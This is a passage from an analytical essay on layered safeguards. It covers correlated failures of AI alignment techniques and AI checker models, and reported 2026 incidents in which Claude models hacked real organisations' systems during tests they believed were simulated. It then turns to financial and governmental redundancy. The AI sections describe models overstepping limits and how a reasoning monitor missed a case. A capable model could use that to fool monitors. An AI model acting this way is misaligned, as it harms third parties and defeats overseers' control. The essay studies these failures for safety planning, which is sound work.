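2. Ability: models become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
3. Deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share people's goals.
4. Collusion: AI systems work together against the people who use one to check another.
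5. Spillover: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
6. Judging: it is not much easier to judge a piece of work than to do it.
7. Generalisation: models carry their safety training over to new situations in dangerous ways.

In this version of their table, "yes" means that the condition could make the technique fail.

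| Technique | Cost | Ability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
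| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three cheap techniques, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, have almost the same weaknesses. The last two match in every column, and human feedback differs only because it involves no second AI that the model could collude with. A developer who used all three might catch more ordinary mistakes, but could gain little extra protection against a model that had learned early in training to deceive its trainers.

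These entries are Dung and Mai's judgements from published research, and they call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so two techniques with the same "yes" need not fail together. For example, early deception might defeat one of them nine times in ten and the other three times in ten. The table therefore shows where assuming independence would be rash, but not how strong the dependence is. The cost column covers a different kind of failure, because an expensive technique may work well and still protect nobody if developers don't use it.

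Dung and Mai's table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they warn that models working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. They also suggest in the discussion that only debate and Scientist AI avoid the problem of early deception. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two, which matters because they recommend it, along with Scientist AI, for having the fewest. Less importantly, they count great ability as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text but mark it "unclear" in the table. In the discussion they also overlook that representation engineering depends on how models generalise, although they say so in the table and earlier in the text.

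Among the affordable combinations, Dung and Mai favour debate with representation engineering, which share only one weakness in their table, generalisation. But they knew of no leading model that had debate built into its training, so the combination is still a research proposal. Representation engineering and Scientist AI have no weakness in common, even after correcting the table to match the text. Developers might be able to use both, since a Scientist AI could in principle check the actions of a system trained in another way. Scientist AI's high cost gives companies a reason not to build it, but Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might.

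They also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from the existing safeguards. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. One addition fails 5 per cent of the time overall, but 40 per cent of the time when the existing safeguard has failed. Another fails 20 per cent of the time, whether or not the existing safeguard fails. Both safeguards would fail together 4 per cent of the time with the more reliable addition, and 2 per cent of the time with the less reliable one.

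### The same wrong answers

Developers increasingly use one model to check another, which works only if the checker can detect the other model's mistakes. When AI agents each wrote a version of the same program, the versions shared faults far more often than would be expected if the faults were independent. Researchers have also measured how much different models' answers to test questions overlap.

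Using models from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers three sets of data, the largest with 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from Meta, one developed from the other, did so 97 per cent of the time on one set of questions. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22 per cent of all the questions. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

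In the same paper, more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. For example, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions even if their errors are independent. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Mistakes in the tests' answer keys may explain some of it, because two excellent models that both give the right answer will both be marked wrong.

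Stronger models can repeat a larger share of each other's errors and still have fewer errors in common. Suppose a weak model and its checker each get 20 per cent of questions wrong, and the checker repeats 30 per cent of the model's errors, so they share errors on 6 per cent of questions. A stronger model and its checker each get 5 per cent wrong, and the checker repeats 80 per cent of the model's errors, so they share errors on 4 per cent. The stronger pair is better overall, but its checker notices only one error in five, compared with seven in ten for the weaker pair. *Great Models Think Alike* warns that as models' mistakes become harder for humans to spot, people will rely more on AI checkers just as those checkers become less independent.

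AI models' forecasting errors also seem to be strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15 per cent. At a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be 53 per cent. The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from other research.

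All three papers measured ordinary mistakes rather than attempts to cause harm, mostly in models that newer ones have surpassed. Their results are still a good reason to test a pair of models for shared errors before counting them as two safeguards.

### A simulation with a real internet connection

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In July it attributed the error to a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the tests. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that the released versions have.

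The false belief that the test was sealed off from real systems seems to have weakened more than one layer. It presumably made running the models without their usual safeguards look harmless. Because the instructions also stated it, the models had a reason to treat real targets as part of the exercise. Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the most serious case because it relied on the model's statement that everything was simulated.

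But the premise was not the only cause. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it withdrew that view in September after rerunning parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, still tended to continue, and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions although the testers had deliberately connected it to the internet.

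Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they pursued their task recklessly. So there were at least two separate faults, a bad connection and a weakness that training had left in the models. The false premise linked them by giving a model already inclined to continue a justification for doing so. Anthropic says better isolation would have prevented the harm, but it would have left in place a weakness that could cause harm later.

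The results for other safeguards are more encouraging. According to Anthropic, its new monitors that can block actions as they happen catch such behaviour reliably. It also reports that the filters on one of its released models would have stopped all three incidents it studied closely, and that another set would have stopped two. Different monitors therefore had different blind spots, as defence in depth requires. However, Anthropic tested its own safeguards, after the fact and on incidents it already understood. Its tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

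Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity for further cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude might share some blind spots with the models under review because they are from the same family. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

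In a simulated version of the most serious incident, newer Claude models took harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. They did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real situations.

### Low risk from models with limited abilities

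Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a layered argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. The misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and severe misalignment that affects everything a model does and has gone unnoticed is very unlikely. If misalignment occurs anyway, safeguards may still prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic calls this "likely" for milder kinds of misalignment but only "somewhat likely" for the severe, unnoticed kind.

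Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not sure that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They described the review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it removed nothing.

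METR had doubted the other layers before. METR (2025) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. In March, METR (2026) warned that a later set of alignment tests might be less informative than it looked, because models may recognise when they are being tested. Mock attacks on American nuclear plants have a similar problem when the guards know about them in advance. The hacking incidents show the opposite danger, that a model that behaves worse when it treats its surroundings as a test can do real damage if it is wrong.

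Limited ability is an odd safeguard to rely on, because developers are working to remove it. In safety-factor terms, each more capable model increases the load, and nobody has measured the strength of the safeguards well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), evhub, a researcher at Anthropic, likewise considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

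Three parts of Anthropic's argument could also fail together if a model had stronger covert abilities than its developers realised. It might behave well in alignment tests, give monitors a convincing account of its actions and find gaps in its isolation. Suppose four safeguards each stop nine out of ten harmful attempts and fail independently against ordinary models. All four would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is capable enough to defeat every safeguard of this kind, the total chance of failure rises to about 1.01 per cent, and adding ten more such safeguards would only reduce it to about 1 per cent.

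Layered safeguards can still help against capable systems. A model that can defeat one safeguard cannot necessarily defeat them all, and a failed attempt may alert people in time. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between models, and it has since added tests and monitors for what went wrong. Such warnings are very useful while the damage is still limited. But the models in these incidents made no effort to avoid detection, so the incidents provide little evidence about how the same safeguards would perform against a model that did. Societal resilience may not compensate if those safeguards fail, since Baum doubts that it would achieve much against a superintelligent opponent.

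Dung and Mai conclude from the overlap between techniques that, if the failures of all available safeguards are closely linked, developers should proceed more cautiously with systems that could cause a catastrophe. They also suggest keeping alternative training methods in reserve in case models trained in the usual way begin to resist shutdown.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Limiting a model's abilities is closer to inherently safe design than to adding another barrier, because it limits the hazard itself. But Cotra adds that there is no settled way to measure whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the existing tests. Developers therefore have no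 agreed way to decide how much ability their safeguards can withstand, or when it would be safe to speed up again.

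## Which engineering assumptions hold for whole societies

AI developers' layered safeguards, Jebari's refuges and the three layers of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues all borrow from engineering. The case for borrowing has three premises:

1. Engineers cannot foresee every failure or put a sound probability on each, and people who plan for global catastrophes are in the same position.
2. Some engineering tactics reduce harm even when nobody has identified its cause.
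3. Societies can adopt those tactics.

If all three are true, societies can protect themselves against catastrophes that nobody has foreseen.

Engineers and people planning against extinction are not ignorant in quite the same way. An engineer may not know what will bring down a bridge, but knows that it will involve too much load or too little strength. People planning against extinction have no such short list. The claim that the tactics work without knowledge of the cause has better support, as Venice's quarantines during the Black Death suggest. The most doubtful assumption is that societies can do what engineers do. Engineers usually have a bounded system with somebody in charge, trials and past failures to learn from, loads that do not adapt, a safe state to fall back to, barriers they can keep separate, and agreement about what counts as failure and who pays.

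In *Managing Extraordinary Risks*, Patrick Helm of New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet argues that governments have much to learn from engineers. Helm recommends controlling known dangers where that is worth the cost, building general resilience against unknown ones, and preparing to adapt when both fall short. Helm cites a 1997 report on how natural hazards could damage Christchurch's infrastructure. The report prompted many upgrades, and when major earthquakes struck 13 years later, critical services survived undamaged or came back quickly. This shows that engineering methods can protect a whole city. But the engineers knew that earthquakes were possible and were strengthening pipes and cables, so the example doesn't show that their methods work against unknown dangers or for institutions.

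### Somebody in charge

One company designs the barriers at Forsmark, and a regulator can stop it. Nobody has similar control over the world's food supply or laboratories. *Black Swans and Financial Stability* (Barth and Schreft, 2025) explains why this matters in finance. If one firm neglects its safety, the precautions of all the others become less valuable. Each firm also bears only part of the damage its failure would cause, so firms as a group spend too little on protection.

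Barth and Schreft therefore look to the government, because it can tax, regulate and absorb losses that would ruin any firm. They do not think officials are better than bankers at spotting danger, and they note in a footnote that their argument assumes a well-functioning official sector. No single government has that power when a pandemic or a dangerous technology crosses borders.

Yet protection can arise without a designer. More than a dozen American agencies share responsibility for food safety, and the federal government has 82 programmes to improve teaching and 47 for job training and employment. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), traces such overlap to congressional committees, which create programmes to protect and extend their own jurisdiction. This redundancy arises "by accident rather than by design", but it may still be useful. Food stamps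 and a tax credit for low earners both relieve poverty, so one may help a family that the other misses.

Legal scholars who defend overlapping programmes compare them to an airliner's spare engines. The comparison holds only if the programmes fail independently, and a single round of budget cuts could weaken both. If nobody planned the overlap, probably nobody checked whether the programmes could fail together.

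Putting one body in charge of everything is also dangerous, because its mistakes then affect everyone, as Britain's reliance on a plan for influenza showed. Helm also cites a 2009 book, *Resilient Nation*, which argues that centralised authority and specialised emergency services can make a society more brittle. So a society can do without a single designer, but somebody needs the authority to look for weaknesses that several barriers share and to get them fixed. Inherently safe design is more demanding, because the world stays free of mirror bacteria, for example, only if everyone who could make them chooses not to.

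### Overlapping agencies as an experiment

Nobody can test a civilisation until it fails, the way SKB can crush a test canister. Even in structural engineering, according to work that Helm cites, structures fail thousands of times more often than engineers predict. Engineers can tolerate such poor predictions because they see the failures and correct their designs. People who prepare for an unprecedented catastrophe may predict just as poorly, but they have no earlier failures to learn from.

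Past failures also become less instructive when the system changes. Airliners change so slowly that a lesson from the 1950s still applies. Barth and Schreft describe finance, by contrast, as a complex adaptive system, a large network whose parts and connections change as they react to each other. Deposit insurance had made bank runs much less of a threat, but the runs that followed Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 showed that online banking and the growth of uninsured deposits had changed the danger.

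The political scientist Martin Landau proposed a way for governments to learn without waiting for disaster. His *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) opens with a flight that landed safely despite a faulty rudder. Landau attributes the reliability of airliners to redundancy and argues that government needs it too. In the central passage, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argues that every plan becomes an experiment once somebody carries it out, so agencies should try competing plans at the same time and keep them separate. An organisation without redundancy cannot detect its own errors because it has nothing to compare its results with.

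Acquisition Talk, a blog about American defence purchasing, cites the F-35 fighter as a clear example of what happens without such comparisons. Planners committed early to a single programme that would last for decades. Congress authorised two manufacturers to produce rival engines, but Doran notes that the House voted in 2011 to stop funding one of them.

Later researchers asked when overlap is worthwhile. In *Parallel Systems* (1985), Jonathan Bendor examined public transport in American cities and argued that a second agency can improve reliability even if its failures are not fully independent of the first's. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) extended Landau's theory to cover two kinds of error, which for NASA are launching an unsafe shuttle and grounding a safe one. Whether a second office helps depends on which error matters more and on how the offices combine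 their decisions.

Suppose that each office wrongly approves 10 per cent of unsafe launches and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe ones, and that the offices make their mistakes independently.

| Who has to approve | Unsafe launches approved | Safe launches blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One office | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Both of two offices | 1 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Either of two offices | 19 per cent | 1 per cent |
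| Any two of three offices | 2.8 per cent | 2.8 per cent |

The spare engines on an airliner correspond to the third row, because any one of them can do the job. That arrangement suits a search for a vaccine, in which a second laboratory should not need the first one's permission. It would be dangerous for deciding whether to build a hazardous organism, because one careless approval is enough to do harm. Several parties should each be able to veto such a project, even though this will block some harmless research.

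Unlike engines, agencies also have aims of their own. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a politician who decides how many agencies to give a task. Using several agencies can help when all of their aims differ from the politician's. It helps less if one agency already has similar aims, and may be unnecessary if the politician can take the task away from an agency that disobeys. If each agency leaves the effort to the others, the shirking that worried Sagan, several can achieve less than one. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes the same problem in lawmaking, where several reviewers who rely on each other to gather information can produce worse laws than a single chamber.

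Doran would let committees keep developing rival proposals but take away some of their power to turn each one into a separate programme. This would save money but give up much of what Landau wanted, because a rejected proposal produces no results to compare. The choice should depend partly on how often the problem occurs. Food agencies can learn from outbreaks every year, but two agencies preparing against human extinction could work for a century without finding out whose plan was better. Exercises could still expose faults in both plans.

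### When the load adapts

A storm strikes strong and weak buildings alike, but an attacker can look for the weak ones. Suppose a country has ten equally valuable sites and can afford protection that halves the damage at five of them. If a storm is equally likely to hit any site, this protection cuts the expected damage by a quarter. If an attacker can see which sites are protected and can reach the others just as easily, the expected damage does not fall unless the country protects all ten.

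Attackers can also try again. Suppose a set of barriers stops all but one in 1,000 attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. But if each failed attempt brings a 1 per cent chance of capture, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is only about 9 per cent, however many attempts they are willing to make. Layers can therefore work against attackers, provided that failed attempts put them at risk of capture. An attacker who can practise in secret on a copy of the defences avoids that risk.

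People can defeat a protective rule without wanting to cause harm. Barth and Schreft describe how financial firms move risky business to places that regulations do not cover. When regulators extend the rules, firms move it again. Barth and Schreft propose making policies universal, with few exceptions, so that firms have nowhere left to move it. They compare their principles to those for building in an earthquake zone with hidden, shifting faults. The comparison is imperfect because earthquakes, unlike firms, do not move to where the rules are weakest. Even a rule that covers a whole country leaves firms free to take their business abroad.

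Firms may also take more risk if they expect the government to rescue them. Barth and Schreft find this far-fetched, because governments rescue firms only in a general crisis, and a firm would have to guess which risk will cause the next one. They think firms are more likely to copy their competitors' risks for fear of falling behind. But firms that take the same risks tend to fail together, which is when a rescue is likely. Barth and Schreft acknowledge that copying competitors may seem worthwhile even after a crisis, if the crisis ends in a broad bailout. Their argument is therefore a reason to doubt that firms deliberately gamble on a rescue, but not that they copy each other's risks.

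Some measures leave an attacker much less room to adapt. A respirator protects its wearer from both natural and engineered airborne germs, although a determined attacker might choose another route of infection. None of this resolves Baum's doubts about defending against an opponent far more powerful than humanity.

### Falling back safely

A train is usually safe once it has stopped, but an airliner cannot stop in mid-air, and the reactors at Fukushima still needed cooling after they had shut down. When stopping is not enough, engineers try to keep the essential functions going until people can deal with the problem. Societies need the same approach, because people still need food while they work out what has gone wrong.

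Barth and Schreft apply this idea to finance. They define resilience as the ability to withstand a shock without damage that threatens the system's survival. Beyond a point they call the "cliff", the system is too damaged to function, for instance because much of it is insolvent. They want policies to be systemic and adaptable. Systemic policies keep the system's critical functions going even if individual firms fail. Adaptable policies adjust to new conditions with little need for anyone to make a decision.

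Automatic stabilisers respond to a shock without anyone having to make a new decision. American stock exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 share index falls by 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day, and at 20 per cent they close until the next day. Unemployment insurance pays out more when more people lose their jobs, without a new law. But regulators have to decide to raise banks' countercyclical capital buffer, and the increase takes effect 12 months later. Barth and Schreft suggest raising it automatically by perhaps 0.1 per cent a quarter while profits are growing.

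An automatic stabiliser needs a signal to trigger it, as a dead man's handle does. Barth and Schreft suggest watching for rapid growth in trading, profits or the number of participants, because booms came before the crashes of 1929 and 2008. These signals may catch many unfamiliar crises, but the choice of signals depends on past crises. They also class Covid-19 as a black swan, and no market boom could have warned of a new virus. They admit that policymakers may not know where the cliff is.

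Governments can fall back on emergency powers, which let them act quickly and suspend some ordinary rules. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, warn that leaders often use such powers to strengthen their own position, and that temporary measures can become permanent. They cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. This does not prove that the powers caused the deaths, since a government that is coping badly may use more of them, but it does suggest that emergency rule is not a safe state in the way that a stopped train is.

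Stopping a protective measure can itself be dangerous. If countries cooled the climate by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and a war then ended the spraying for a long time, the warming it had masked would return quickly. Cremer and Kemp use this "termination shock" to show why planners should not assess hazards one at a time. Planners should also ask what would happen if a protective measure that has to run continuously stopped.

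### Keeping barriers apart

Engineers can put two pumps in separate buildings, but social institutions are harder to separate because they share money, suppliers and staff. Barth and Schreft note that many financial firms now buy software and other services from the same few companies.

Barth and Schreft's own proposals face this difficulty. They amount to defence in depth for finance, with automatic stabilisers backed first by buffers (funds that firms set aside for bad times) and then by backstops (such as emergency lending by the central bank). To make the buffers universal, every company with limited liability would have to save 1 per cent of its profits in its first profitable year, 2 per cent in the next, and so on up to a maximum. If the maximum were at least 10 per cent, a company with steady profits would have saved 55 per cent of one year's profit after ten years.

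Universal rules can make everyone vulnerable to the same thing. If all companies held their buffers in the same easily sold asset and needed cash in the same week, they would have to sell at once, and the price could collapse. Even the market for US government bonds, which investors normally regard as among the easiest assets to sell, became unstable in March 2020. Regulators could tell firms to hold different assets, but each exception would give firms something to exploit, so regulators may have to accept more evasion to get fewer common-cause failures.

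America's large-value payment systems show that institutions can sometimes achieve useful separation. The Federal Reserve Banks own and run Fedwire, while private financial institutions own CHIPS. If CHIPS broke down, Fedwire could serve as a backup. Banks use Fedwire routinely, so its faults are unlikely to stay hidden for years, as they can in an untested standby pump. The two systems could still share a weakness, such as dependence on the same power grid, but many social barriers are less independent than this. For example, several cheap methods of training AI could fail under almost the same conditions.

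### Who decides what counts as failure?

People disagree much more about when a society has failed than about when a bridge has. Barth and Schreft count only the breakdown of the system's critical functions as failure, so their systemic policies do not try to prevent individual bankruptcies or job losses. That is a reasonable aim for a central bank, but somebody who loses a job in a crisis that leaves those functions working may still consider it a failure. Helm says that a community needs an agreed view of what would speed up or slow down its recovery, and that planners must consider trust and public acceptance as well as costs.

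Cremer and Kemp think that existential risk researchers often settle such questions on other people's behalf. They mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs: that exploring posthuman ways of living is valuable, that people should maximise total well-being, and that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. They argue that few people hold all three. Under a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, permanent failure to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would then fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

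They also object to lists of threats. Researchers tend to ask whether a hazard such as climate change could kill everyone by itself, when they should ask how much it adds to the overall danger. That depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how people respond. A moderate volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it disrupted critical infrastructure.

Finally, Cremer and Kemp argue that expected-value calculations are least reliable where probabilities are tiny and poorly known, and that they can make personal values look objective. They quote a calculation by Bostrom that assumes a 1 per cent chance of 10⁵⁴ future people. On those figures, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ is worth 10³² expected lives, far more than saving everyone alive today.

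The engineers' tactics avoid much of this. A regulator can require a second barrier without estimating how many people will live in the next million years. Planners of a food reserve can start from what people need rather than from a list of threats, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp recommend. But somebody still has to choose the barriers, so the disagreement about values remains. For example, whether a government should pay for Jebari's refuge or prepare to feed billions depends partly on how much it values people who do not yet exist.

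Calling something a barrier can also hide its effects on people. Bostrom has argued that preventing the misuse of very dangerous technologies may require constant surveillance of everyone. An engineer's diagram would show that surveillance as one more layer of defence. Cremer and Kemp point out that an authoritarian government could take it over, so people who fear tyranny more than terrorism would see it as a hazard. Design tactics therefore shift much of the power from the people who estimate probabilities to the people who decide what counts as a barrier.

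Some measures depend less than others on agreement about what a good future looks like. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter. Food reserves would help on nearly any view of a good future, so planners can start on them without settling the philosophical argument. Surveillance requires having that argument first. Cremer and Kemp favour democratic deliberation. It is slow and leaves out future people, but a government can hold it years before an emergency.

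They also suggest a threshold of plausibility to keep resources from going to far-fetched dangers, and they complain that AI gets priority over risks with better evidence. Some threshold is necessary, but evidence about a new technology can arrive late. Claude models, for example, had broken into real organisations' systems before Anthropic understood how recklessly they would pursue a task. General reserves and backups partly address this problem because they are useful even if the speculative danger turns out not to be real.

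An engineer can include the price of a spare pump in the plant's budget, but the cost of an extra government agency may fall on people outside the government and never appear in its accounts. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* examines partnerships between government and private contractors in China. More redundancy among the agencies involved was associated with higher compliance costs for contractors, and higher compliance costs were associated with a greater likelihood that the contract would end early.

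### What can be borrowed

The tactics differ in how much they depend on the engineers' advantages.

| Tactic | Does it carry over? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves of food, equipment and money | Well | They help against many causes, and each country or firm can build its own |
| Regular tests of standby measures | Well | They reveal hidden faults even if the hazard never occurs |
| Overlapping agencies | Under conditions | Any one can do the job alone, and they do not share a weakness |
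| Several vetoes on a dangerous activity | Under conditions | Reviewers do their own checking, and nobody can go elsewhere for approval |
| Layers against attackers | Under conditions | Failed attempts are likely to expose the attacker |
| Automatic stabilisers | Under conditions | There is a reliable signal, and the response does little harm if it is a false alarm |
| Removing the hazard | Under conditions | Everyone able to recreate it refrains |
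| Multiplying failure probabilities | No | Nobody can show that social barriers fail independently |
| Relying on a long safe record | No | There are no comparable cases, and the system keeps changing |

Safety factors do not fit neatly into any of these groups. Nobody can build a society to withstand twice the expected load of an unknown catastrophe. But planners know how much food and water people need, so they can store twice what a city would use in three months, whatever cuts off the supply. The factor then measures how long people can hold out, but not whether that will be long enough, because the length of the emergency depends on the hazard.

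The value of refuges also depends on the hazard, since they would be decisive only in the narrow range of catastrophes that Beckstead identified. Their residents could practise living underground but not repopulating the Earth.

The two tactics that do not carry over to whole societies are the ones engineers use to demonstrate safety. If a government multiplied the failure rates of its treaties, laboratories and emergency plans, it would have no equivalent of the airliners' flight record to check the result against. It could still have good reasons to strengthen all three, but it would have no basis for claiming that the risk was now one in a million.
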